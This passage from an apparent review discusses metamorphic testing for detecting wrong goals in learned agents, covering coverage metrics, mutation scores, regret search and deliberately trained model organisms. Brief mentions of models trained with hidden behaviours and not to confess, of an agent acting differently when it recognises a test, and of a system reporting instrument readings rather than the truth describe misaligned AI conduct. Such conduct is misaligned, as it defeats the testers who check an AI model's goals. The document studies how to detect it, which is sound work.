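*Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) reports figures closer to that share. In its workflow, one agent based on GPT-5.4-mini proposes relations from a system's specification, and another corrects or drops them. In ten sessions on a simulated oil-cooling system for a ship's engine, the first agent proposed an average of 15.8 relations per session and the second dropped an average of 0.9. A human expert judged the relations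 meaningful and consistent with the specification.

Even so, 25.9% of the resulting tests failed on a simulator that Kulshreshtha and colleagues considered correct, so they count these failures as false alarms. The rate varied from 8% to 47% between sessions. In several cases, an output first moved in the expected direction but then settled at a different value. For example, one relation requires the oil temperature to rise eventually when the engine load increases, but a working controller should return the oil to its set temperature. A relation that sounds right to an expert can still cause false alarms once a program fills in the timing and tolerances.

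Models also make mistakes when they only have to apply relations that people have chosen. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025), four models used predefined relations to turn existing tests of coding problems into new ones. For the most accurate model, 85% of the new tests were correct on one benchmark and 93% on another.

Automatic checks can filter out badly formed relations, but not false ones. *Repository-Aware Metamorphic Relation Generation for Augmented Reality Applications using Large Language Models* (2026) scores relations partly on whether each one names the piece of code it applies to, and also counts near-duplicates. A false relation could easily pass these checks.

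None of these studies asked a model for relations that would expose a wrong goal. A model might help most by listing features that always accompanied the target in the training levels, since the tester can check each suggestion against those levels.

### What to check before using a relation

A relation for testing goals should hold for every acceptable way of pursuing the intended goal, such as when the agent can choose between equally short routes. Many relations are valid only for some inputs. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) deals with this by restricting the test data, for example to positive whole numbers. The equivalent for the mouse is to move the cheese only to squares the mouse can reach.

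The relation should also be able to expose a proxy that the tester has named, which requires a distinguishing level. The tester should work out what an agent with that proxy would do in both cases, and drop the relation if the agent would pass.

In a simple game, the tester can check both properties by writing small programs that play it. Programs that pursue the intended goal in different acceptable ways should all satisfy the relation, and a program that pursues the proxy should break it. These programs would serve the same purpose as mutants in ordinary software testing, although this is a suggestion and not a published method.

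The agent must also be competent in the follow-up case. Valle and colleagues used only source cases in which the robot had succeeded, because starting from failures could have inflated the number of violations. Success in the source case doesn't guarantee that the robot could cope with the changed scene, so the tester needs separate evidence of skill, such as the agent getting round a new obstacle.

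Finally, different relations should vary different features. Ten relations that each move the cheese to a different square may reveal a lot about one proxy, but they won't expose an attraction to yellow objects.

### How few relations can be enough

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) asked university students with no experience of metamorphic testing to write relations for five Java programs. The students wrote 99 relations in total, with 16 to 27 for each program. The researchers then counted how many mutants each relation detected.

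Liu and colleagues put the counts on a common scale, with 0 for a tester who notices only crashes and 1 for a tester with a perfect oracle. Nineteen of the 99 relations scored at least 0.9 on their own, while 14 scored below 0.1. On average, three to six arbitrarily selected relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. The 2018 survey by Chen and colleagues reported a similar result. The weakest selections tended to contain relations about the same property of the program, and Liu and colleagues concluded that diverse relations worked better.

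They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that good relations make the program behave very differently in the source and follow-up cases. For an agent, this finding favours changes that require a competent player to take a new route, such as moving the cheese across the maze.

The figure of three to six relations doesn't apply to wrong goals. A coding fault often disturbs outputs across many kinds of input, so several unrelated relations can catch it, but a proxy goal shows only in levels that distinguish it from the intended goal.

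The relation that an agent breaks most often isn't necessarily the most informative. Adding irrelevant objects caused the most violations in the robot-arm tests, but needless changes in an arm's path are usually weak evidence about the agent's goal.

### Learning which relations to run

When each test takes a lot of time or computing power, the tester can choose relations based on the results so far. In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) do this with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses earlier results and a description of the current case to select a relation. The description helps because a transformation can affect some cases much more than others. In their tests of an image classifier, turning a picture upside down caused errors for 92% of horses but only 15% of aeroplanes.

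Their tool, Tetraband, has seven transformations, including blurring, inverting the colours and rotating the image. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a source image and run the classifier on it.
2. Use another trained network to summarize the image as 512 numbers.
3. Choose a transformation based on those numbers and past results, with some random choices so that the tool keeps trying alternatives.
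4. If the transformation is a rotation or a shear, use another bandit to choose the angle.
5. Run the classifier on the altered image and compare the two labels.
6. Give the main bandit a reward of 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't, then update its estimates.

The bandits that choose angles have a different reward. A change of label after a 5-degree turn earns 10,000 points, and each further 5 degrees halves the reward. This steers the tool toward the smallest turn that causes a violation.

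The classifier was right on 96.6% of the original images, 72.9% of the images altered by randomly chosen transformations, and 54.0% of the images altered by transformations that Tetraband chose. Choosing and learning raised the time per image from 0.06 to 0.1 seconds, but trying every option would have required 59 altered versions of each image.

The method is good at finding violations, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they are real faults. If one of the relations is invalid, the bandit may learn to use it constantly because it produces many false alarms. The bandit could also favour capability failures over wrong goals. For example, if dimming the lights makes a mouse wander and miss the cheese in 60% of levels, while moving the cheese sends the mouse to the cheese's old corner in 40%, the bandit would learn to dim the lights.

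Spieker and Gotlieb tested only image models. A tester could adapt their method to goals by rewarding the bandit only when the agent reaches the place that a named proxy predicts. The tester would also need to reduce the reward for finding the same proxy repeatedly, because otherwise the bandit could earn high rewards without finding others.

### Extending the rules an agent already follows

In their three-stage method, LEGIBLE, Tappler and colleagues start from the agent's own behaviour but use reward to decide whether a relation has revealed a weakness.

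In the first, a program analyzes 600 games played by the agent and extracts simple rules for when the agent takes or avoids an action. The program keeps a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of situations. One rule for a Pac-Man agent was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

The tester then supplies relations that extend each rule to similar situations. A relation for Pac-Man pairs the action "north" with "east", and the feature "wall to the north" with "wall to the east". It turns the rule above into "don't go east if there is a wall to the east". For driving, the relations swap left and right lane changes, or extend a rule about one nearby car to the others. The tester has to know which actions and features correspond, but doesn't need to know which action is best.

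In the last stage, the agent plays under the extended rules, which block some actions or require others. If its average reward is significantly higher than without the rules, the agent has a weakness, because it acted well in one situation but not in a related one.

In six Pac-Man environments, 8% to 16% of the sets of extended rules revealed a weakness, compared with 0% to 4% for randomly generated rules. Results were less clear in five driving environments, where the extended rules succeeded 5% to 16% of the time and the random ones 0% to 24%, with the random rules ahead in three environments. (The paper's text gives 5% to 24% for the extended rules, but its tables don't support the 24%.) Knowledge of the game therefore helped a lot in Pac-Man, but the driving relations may have been poorly chosen.

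Combining the helpful rules also improved the agents' play. In the full-sized Pac-Man level with capsules, the average reward rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while agents that had trained for twice as long averaged 1,552.4.

These weaknesses look like gaps in skill. Some of the Pac-Man agents, for example, apparently wasted moves trying to walk into walls. The method would probably miss a wrong goal if the tester ran it only in levels like those used in training. The corner-seeking mouse already earns nearly all the available reward there, so no rule could improve its score much. To detect the wrong goal, the tester would have to measure reward in levels where the cheese has moved.

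The tester might still find proxies to test in the extracted rules. If the rules depend on open paths and corners but never on the cheese, the agent may not be looking for cheese. The tester would need some levels with the cheese away from the corner here too.

### A yellow line beside a wall

Suppose designers have trained an agent to fetch a yellow line in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. The agent always starts at 5. In training, the line is always at 9, next to a brick wall at 10. The run ends if the agent touches any line or gem. If it touches neither within 20 moves, the tester records its position after the 20th.

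The features that accompanied the line suggest four proxies: go right, go to the wall, go to the nearest yellow thing, and go to the nearest line. The tester considers four changes, each made separately to the training layout. The table shows where an agent with each proxy would finish.

| Change | Required end cell | Go right | Go to the wall | Go to yellow things | Go to lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
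| Move the yellow line to 2 | 2 | 9, fail | 9, fail | 2, pass | 2, pass |
| Move only the wall, to 0 | 9 | 9, pass | 1, fail | 9, pass | 9, pass |
| Add a yellow gem at 3 | 9 | 9, pass | 9, pass | 3, fail | 9, pass |
| Add a red line at 3 | 9 | 9, pass | 9, pass | 9, pass | 3, fail |

The gem and the red line are on the left so that they don't block the way to the yellow line. They are also closer to the agent than the yellow line is. If they were farther away, agents that go to the nearest yellow thing or the nearest line would reach the yellow line first and pass the test.

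To find the smallest set of tests that exposes all four proxies, the tester can look for proxies that fail only one test. Only moving the yellow line exposes "go right", only the gem exposes "go to yellow things", and only the red line exposes "go to lines". All three tests are therefore necessary, and they are enough because moving the yellow line also exposes "go to the wall".

But these three tests can't distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", because an agent with either proxy finishes at 9 every time. Moving only the wall separates them, since one agent still goes to 9 and the other goes to 1. The wall test exposes no additional proxies, but the tester needs it to find out which goal the agent has. On its own it would be a poor test, because an agent that goes right would pass.

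The tester could also combine several changes in one level. Li, Liu and colleagues report that combined relations usually take less effort per fault found. Suppose the yellow line is at 2, the gem at 6, the red line at 7 and the wall at 10. An agent with the intended goal goes to 2, and an agent with any of the four proxies walks into the gem at 6. This single test exposes all four proxies but doesn't show which one the agent has.

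Combining changes can also hide a proxy. If the tester moves the yellow line to 2 and the wall to 0, the two changes recreate the training layout in reverse, so an agent that heads for the wall touches the line on the way and passes the test.

The results for "go right" could also occur because the agent never had to walk left in training and may be unable to. If the agent was heading for the wall, the wall test rules this out, because the agent walks left to reach the wall. An agent that goes right never walks left in any of the four tests, so they don't show whether it can. To check, the tester could replace the corridor with a room where the way to the right-hand end begins with a few steps to the left.

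## What a passed test suite leaves untested

An agent that passes all the tests for the yellow line probably has none of the four proxies the tester listed, but it may have another that isn't on the list. Software testers estimate how much a suite leaves out by measuring its coverage, the share of some set of things that the tests exercise. For a learned agent, the set could contain situations, relations or possible wrong goals. High coverage of one of these is weak evidence of high coverage of the others.

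| Coverage of | What the tester counts | How a suite can score well and miss a corner-seeking mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Levels, behaviours or parts of the network exercised | It has thousands of mazes, all with the cheese in the corner |
| Relations | Different relations checked | It has many relations, none of which moves the cheese |
| Possible wrong goals | Goals that at least one test would expose | The tester's list of goals leaves out the corner |

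### Counting active neurons

For ordinary programs, testers often count the lines of code that a suite runs. This count is little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold during the tests. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

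The choice of threshold makes a large difference to neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four of them count as active at a threshold of 0, which gives 67% coverage, but only one does at a threshold of 0.75, which gives 17%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage makes a better suite. They modified two standard methods for making small changes to images that cause a network to err, so that the changes would also activate more neurons. They then generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. This is strong evidence against using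 neuron coverage as a target, though it concerns errors caused by small changes to images, not wrong goals. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes another study in which retraining on coverage-guided tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in the models' quality.

Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, published in 2023, has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 bring it down to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but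 the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

None of these measures accounts for the agent's goal. Thousands of mazes with different walls and colours might activate every neuron in the mouse's network even if the cheese is in the corner every time.

### Counting different behaviours

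A tester can also count the different behaviours an agent shows. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding different kinds of failure is more useful than finding many similar crashes, and suggests that behavioural diversity can measure coverage. It searches for diverse behaviours with quality diversity optimization, a family of algorithms that evolve a varied collection of solutions. In one version, the tester divides the possible behaviours into a grid. The search repeatedly alters the starting situation, runs the agent, and finds the grid cell that matches what the agent did. It keeps the new situation if the cell is empty or if the agent earned less reward than in the situation already there.

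This should help find wrong goals that the tester hasn't thought of, although Mazouni and colleagues don't discuss goals. Suppose the grid records where the mouse finishes, and the search can move the cheese. A mouse that seeks the cheese would gradually fill the grid, while one that seeks the corner would leave most of it empty, and the tester would notice that it always finished in the same place however much the levels varied. If the search can change only the walls and the starting point, the cheese stays in the corner and both mice will finish there.

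### Comparing what the two runs exercise

Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025), in *Metamorphic Coverage*, designed a measure specifically for metamorphic tests. It counts the code that one run of a pair executes and the other doesn't:

MC(a, b) = (Cov(a) ∪ Cov(b)) − (Cov(a) ∩ Cov(b))

Here Cov(a) is the set of lines that the program runs on input a. The paper's example is a program that should return the absolute difference between two numbers. It has one branch for when the first number is larger and another for all other cases, which wrongly adds 1. Given 2 and 3, the program returns 2. If the tester swaps the numbers, the program uses the other branch and returns 1, which exposes the fault. If the tester instead adds 3 to both numbers, the program uses the faulty branch again and still returns 2, so the relation holds. Metamorphic coverage is two lines for the swap and zero for the addition.

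Ba and colleagues tried metamorphic coverage on database systems, compilers and programs that solve logical formulas. For 50 of 64 known bugs, the code it counted overlapped with the code that programmers later changed to fix the bug. A test generator guided by the measure found 41% more bugs than one guided by ordinary code coverage. But they note that a relation can expose a bug even when its metamorphic coverage is zero, and that 100% coverage doesn't mean a program has been thoroughly tested.

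For a neural network, the tester would have to compare active neurons instead of lines, which could be misleading in a test for wrong goals. Suppose the mouse ignores cheese, so nearly the same neurons are active after the tester moves the cheese. Metamorphic coverage would be close to zero, and a tester who kept only high-coverage pairs would discard the pair that exposes the fault. This is an inference, since Ba and colleagues didn't test learned policies.

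### Counting relations

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, measure a test suite by its relations as well as its inputs. Under their criterion, the tester picks a number k and checks every source case with at least k relations, each requiring a different form of relationship between the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, suites that scored higher on this measure usually detected more faults. They set a minimum number because nobody can list all the properties a correct program must have, so there is no complete set of relations to cover. Li, Zheng and colleagues likewise say that their nine relations for learned agents aren't meant to be complete.

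A suite can easily meet the criterion without testing the mouse's goal. Suppose k is 3 and the cheese is in the corner of an open grid. Repainting the floor should leave the end cell the same, removing an obstacle shouldn't increase the number of moves, and starting one square further from the cheese should add exactly one move. These three relations take different forms, but a mouse that seeks the corner rather than the cheese satisfies them all.

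### What a mutation score measures

Researchers often judge a set of relations by its mutation score:

score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves just like the original, so no test could detect it. The mutation score is useful only if the mutants resemble the faults the tester cares about. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' experiments with learned agents, most mutants didn't resemble agents with a wrong goal.

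| | Cart Pole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the original agent | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Tasks completed by the median mutant | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Mutants at least as successful as the original | 4 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

Li, Zheng and colleagues made the mutants by damaging trained networks, for example by shuffling weights or blocking neurons, and didn't retrain them. An agent with the wrong goal should still complete nearly all its tasks in situations like those in training, where these figures were measured. In Cart Pole, only 4 of the 80 mutants did as well as the original, so a set of relations could miss all four and still detect 95% of the mutants. The high detection rates reported earlier show that the relations work well for detecting broken agents, but they are very weak evidence that the relations would detect competent agents with the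 wrong goal.

The usual defence of simple mutants is the coupling effect hypothesis, which holds that tests that detect all the simple mutants will also detect a large share of the complex ones (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023, *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*). But a wrong goal isn't a combination of small faults in a network, so there is little reason to expect the hypothesis to apply.

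In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about ordinary software. They made mutants that change what a calculation means, for example by breaking a conservation law. Only about 5% of these overlapped with the 1,250 mutants that a standard tool made by editing the code. Relations aimed at the property a mutant disturbed scored 0.275 on average, compared with 0.061 for other relations. The gap was smaller than the threshold the researchers had set for a large effect, and the 12 programs were tiny. Still, the result suggests that testers should choose mutants with the kinds of faults they want to find.

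Some tools introduce faults during training, which could produce a skilled agent with the wrong goal. Tambon and colleagues add noise to the reward or scramble the agent's experience, among other changes. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) bases its mutants on faults that developers had reported online. Its catalogue includes poorly designed rewards and always starting the agent in the same state, both of which could easily teach the agent a proxy for the intended goal. Most of the other faults, such as too little training, would only make an agent worse at its task.

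Testers also need a suitable way to tell whether a training-time mutant differs from the original. Tambon and colleagues compare the rewards of normal and mutated agents in environments with varied physical properties, such as the mass of the pole. In mazes with the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking mutant would earn the same reward as a cheese-seeker. A tester might then classify the mutant as equivalent and raise the score by excluding the kind of agent the test was meant to find.

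### Agents trained to have the wrong goal

A better test subject would be an agent deliberately trained to pursue a proxy. A literature search found no study that used such agents to measure how well metamorphic relations detect wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues never trained their mice on the proxy reward. The closest example in reinforcement learning is the set of 298 maze agents that Brown and Young trained to fetch known objects. An agent trained to fetch blue diamonds could stand in for a wrong-goal agent if the tester treated "fetch blue crosses" as the intended goal, but its training didn't include a proxy that coincided with that goal.

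*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, so that others could measure how well various methods uncover them. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder to find. A detection rate measured on agents given a wrong goal by one training method may therefore be a poor estimate for agents trained another way, or for agents that acquire a wrong goal by accident.

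The test subjects also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports an audit of 13 AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that such a model should keep its general abilities, because a damaged model isn't informative about capable ones. The broken game-playing mutants don't meet this condition.

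A tester could train several mouse agents with reward for reaching the corner, in levels where the cheese may be anywhere. The tester would keep only those that reach cheese in the corner as reliably as the original agent and still head for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The suite's score would be the share of these agents it caught. Running the suite on mice known to seek cheese would measure false alarms. If the suite caught 20 out of 20 corner-seeking agents, the tester could rule out, at the 5% level, a miss rate above about 14% for agents trained this way. Agents with mixed goals, such as the mouse that went for cheese only when it was close, would make a harder and more realistic test.

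### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose n features always appeared together in training. In the corridor, the target was always yellow, line-shaped and beside a wall, so n is 3. The number of tests needed to identify the agent's goal depends on what kinds of goal it might have learned.

First assume that the agent pursues any object that has all the features in some set S, and ignores every other object. The training object has every feature, so training is compatible with every possible S. There are 2ⁿ of these sets, or 1,024 for ten features. But n tests are enough to find the right one:

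1. Take the training object and remove one feature, leaving the others in place.
2. If the agent ignores the altered object, the missing feature belongs to S. If it still pursues the object, the feature doesn't.
3. Repeat for each of the other features.

For example, suppose the agent ignores a red line beside a wall and a yellow line in the open, but pursues a yellow gem beside a wall. Then S contains "yellow" and "beside a wall" but not "line-shaped". No method can guarantee finding S in fewer than n tests, because each test has two possible results and fewer than n results can't distinguish 2ⁿ possible sets.

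If the goal can be any yes-or-no function of the features, each combination of features needs its own test, because the agent's response to one combination implies nothing about its response to another. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and only one appears in training. The ten tests that each remove one feature leave 1,013 combinations untested.

Removing one feature at a time can then be misleading. Suppose the agent pursues anything that is yellow or line-shaped. It will pursue the red line, the yellow gem and the yellow line in the open, so the three tests suggest that S is empty and that the agent pursues everything. In fact it would ignore a red gem, which removing two features at once would reveal. With ten features there are 45 pairs, so testing each feature and each pair takes 55 tests rather than 1,023. These tests could still miss a goal that depends on more complicated combinations.

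Brown and Young's results suggest that real goals are simpler than arbitrary functions. A single score per object predicted their agents' choices well. They also built a model that uses a few hidden variables to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, and it fitted the data well. But these were small agents in simple mazes, and even there, training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another.

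If each feature adds a fixed amount to an object's score, n comparisons are again enough to predict every choice. Suppose an agent prefers a yellow line to a red line 90% of the time and to a yellow gem 75% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so being yellow counts for more than being a line. This additive model predicts that the agent will prefer the yellow gem to the red line with odds of 9/3, or 3 to 1, and the yellow line to a red gem with odds of 9 × 3, or 27 to 1. The tester can check both predictions, and if they fail badly, the features interact and the suite needs more combinations.

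These counts treat every feature as either present or absent, but distance varies by degree, and it strongly affected whether one of the maze agents went for the cheese.

### Proxies nobody listed

The calculation also assumes that the tester knows all n features. There may be one that nobody noticed, and no amount of testing on the others is certain to reveal it.

This objection is less damaging to tests that move the target. When the tester moves the cheese, the mouse has to go to the new location to pass. A mouse that follows a proxy that stays behind, such as the corner, a patch of floor or a memorised route, will fail even if the tester never thought of that proxy. The tests miss only proxies that move with the cheese. If the simulator draws a faint shadow under the cheese wherever the tester puts it, a mouse that seeks shadows will pass every moved-cheese test.

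The proxy does no harm if shadows and cheese still always appear together once the agent is in use, but they may later appear separately. Testers can reduce this risk by varying details that seem irrelevant and automating the search for unusual situations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the most effective tools for uncovering hidden behaviours used other models to generate diverse prompts. That supports searching widely, but it can't show that a search has found everything.

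### Agents that are consistently wrong

An agent can pass by making the same mistake in both runs, as with the repainted floor. Friedl and colleagues give an example where this can be hard to notice. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. An honest system reports its best estimate of the weather, but another might report whatever the instruments show. Both give the same answers as long as the instruments work, and the second system's answers can be perfectly consistent.

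Testers can address this by including relations that depend on the intended goal. In a simulation, the tester could jam the wind gauge at "no wind" and give the system evidence that the gauge has jammed. The system's answers about the wind should then stop following the gauge. A system that keeps answering "no wind" fails, even though its answers are consistent. This test is an inference from the example, and it works only where the tester can control or observe the real weather. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could also pass without having the right goal.

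### Training on the tests

Developers who find a violation will want to train the agent until it passes. Passing the same test is then much weaker evidence that the agent has the intended goal, because it may have learned only to satisfy that relation. For example, a mouse trained on cheese in each of the four corners might learn to go to whichever corner contains cheese. It would pass the tests used in its training but ignore cheese in the middle of the maze.

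The theorem by Friedl and colleagues described earlier also applies here. It means that developers can't treat success in training as proof that an agent learned the right goal, even if all the feedback was correct. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce the wrong goal.

The coin experiments by Langosco and colleagues showed how much training on distinguishing levels can reduce goal misgeneralization, so it would be a mistake to keep such levels out of training just to preserve a test. Developers can train on some and hold back others, but the two groups should vary different features. For example, if every training level moves the cheese but leaves it on a dish, a test that moves the cheese and dish together cannot show whether the mouse seeks the dish.

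The counting argument shows how much testing remains. Suppose ten features always coincided, and the agent pursues objects that have every feature in some set. The developers then train it on objects that each lack one of the first five features. If it now responds correctly to those objects, training has settled whether each of the five belongs to the set. The other five features still leave 2⁵, or 32, possible goals, and the tester needs five more tests to identify the agent's goal. If the developers then train on those five tests as well, the tester will need new features, or new combinations of the old ones, to get independent evidence.

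## Use alongside other ways of finding wrong goals

The strongest objection to using metamorphic tests for wrong goals is that a tester who can build a level where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour could just run the agent there and measure its reward. Much of the research on goal misgeneralization does this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, averaged each mouse's return over 256 levels, most of which distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, and never compared levels in pairs. Whether a metamorphic relation adds anything depends on what the tester can measure.

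### When measuring reward is enough

If a simulator reliably computes the intended reward, measuring that reward is simpler than writing relations. A relation that requires the mouse to finish at the cheese's new position then checks little more than whether the mouse earned that reward. Relations are then mainly useful for diagnosis, as when the blocked cell distinguished the corner-seeker from the replayer.

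Reward is less useful when the tester can see whether the agent succeeded but doesn't know how well it could have done. In the keys-and-chests game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the best possible return by having a program try every sensible order of collecting keys and opening chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests there are 21,600 orders, few enough to check, but with 10 of each there would be about 2 × 10¹⁷. The ordering relation suggested earlier, that extra keys shouldn't slow the mouse down, can be tested without calculating the best return.

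Sometimes there is no reward to measure at all, as in the bail experiment, and a relation can still give a verdict.

The reward may also be wrong in exactly the levels that matter. Suppose the simulator rewards the mouse for touching anything yellow, which was harmless in training because only the cheese was yellow. In a level with a yellow ball, a mouse that goes straight to the ball earns full reward. A relation under which the ball shouldn't change where the mouse finishes would catch this, because the tester based the relation on the task, not the reward code.

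### Two theorems about regret

So far the tester has had to find the revealing levels by thinking about proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let a program look for them during training, using regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret in any level where the cheese is reachable and away from the corner, so searching for high-regret levels should find ones that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, even if nobody has named the proxy.

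Their first theorem explains why ordinary training can fail. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share once the agent is in use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1, and in each distinguishing level some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than C of the intended return. Training is never perfect, so assume it finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy in use and satisfies both of these:

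V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

V_use(π) < max V_use − βC

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, which make up only a share α of training, it pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C, but at most 1. With α at 1%, β at 90% and C at 0.5, this policy falls at most 0.01 short in training and more than 0.45 short in use. The theorem shows that training may accept such a policy, but does not show how likely training is to find one.

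The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the worst regret over all levels, called minimax regret. If a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for any mix of levels

V_use(π) ≥ max V_use − ε

The agent is assumed to see the whole level, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, and the lowest possible worst regret is zero. A policy whose worst regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best for every possible mix of levels meets the minimax condition.

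No proxy appears in that condition, so the guarantee covers proxies nobody has thought of. A proven bound on regret would therefore be far stronger evidence than a passed test suite, but a search that finds no high-regret level doesn't prove a bound. The mazes in these experiments measure 13 cells by 13, which allows 2¹⁶⁹ wall patterns, not counting the possible positions of the mouse and the cheese. The guarantee also covers only levels in the space being searched, and it weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level.

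### What the search achieved

The simpler search stored 4,096 levels. It repeatedly sampled new levels, estimated the agent's regret in each and kept those with the highest estimates. A more flexible search, ACCEL, also made 12 small random edits to stored levels and checked the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues paired each search with two ways of estimating regret. One used the true best return, which a program calculated for these games. The other used the highest return the agent had earned in that level.

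In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, about a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. ACCEL with the true best return did well in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When edits could move the cheese, it needed no distinguishing levels at the start. The searches increased training time in the two cheese games from roughly 40 minutes to 80. Longer ordinary training doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training instead of the usual 200 million were still less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods.

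The weak point was the estimate of the best possible return. In keys-and-chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the agent's highest return so far as that estimate. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so its highest return there was low and its estimated regret was small.

This problem would be worse for a tester who used the same estimate on a finished agent, though that is an inference. A mouse that always walks to the corner has never scored in a level where the cheese is elsewhere. Its best and current scores there are both zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, and the search would discard the level that exposes its wrong goal.

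Searching for low reward instead of high regret doesn't work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, unsolvable levels made up around 80% of the store for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents didn't learn to reach cheese reliably even when it was in the corner. As with the unavoidable crashes in LunarLander, a tester can learn little from a bad result without knowing that a better one was possible.

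When an agent breaks an ordering relation by succeeding less often in the easier level, the gap between its two success rates is a lower bound on its regret in that level, measured in success rate. Metamorphic tests could therefore help where nobody can calculate regret, although no published study appears to have combined them with regret in this way for learned goals.

| | Search by regret | Metamorphic test |
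|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | A reward that stays correct in unusual levels | A relation between correct behaviour in two situations |
| Best achievable result | Must be calculated or estimated | Not needed |
| List of proxies | Not needed | Needed to choose decoys and other revealing changes |
| Access | A simulator that can generate many levels | A way to run the agent in both situations |
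| Outcome | High-regret levels and, when used in training, often a better agent | A verdict on each pair and often a clue to the goal |

The search is better for developers who have a good simulator and can still change the agent. An outside tester with a finished agent and no trustworthy reward will usually have to rely on metamorphic relations.

### Separating a wrong goal from incompetence

Neither a broken relation nor high regret shows that the agent was pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues tested a formal way to check, using the two models in their definition of goal misgeneralization, one for agents with a goal and one for "devices" that follow a fixed rule. For a path τ through a level:

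p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over possible rules d. The model with the larger total explains the path better.

In one example on the five-by-five grid, the agent starts halfway along the top row, with the cheese two squares to the left and its usual corner two squares to the right, and moves right twice. Suppose an agent takes the best step toward its goal 85% of the time and each of the other three steps 5% of the time. The path has probability 0.85² = 0.7225 if the goal is the corner and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is the cheese, so the corner is the better explanation by a factor of 289.

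It is much less clear whether the agent has a goal at all. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, the path's average probability under them is 0.3625. An agent that moved at random would produce the path with probability 0.0625, only about a sixth of that, and the rule "always go right" would produce it every time. A tester needs longer paths, preferably with turns that no simple rule would produce.

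Langosco and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal. The devices chose each move based on what was in the cell ahead, such as a wall or an empty space. In the table, a lower number means the model gives the path a higher probability.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of having a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
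| Shortest route to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
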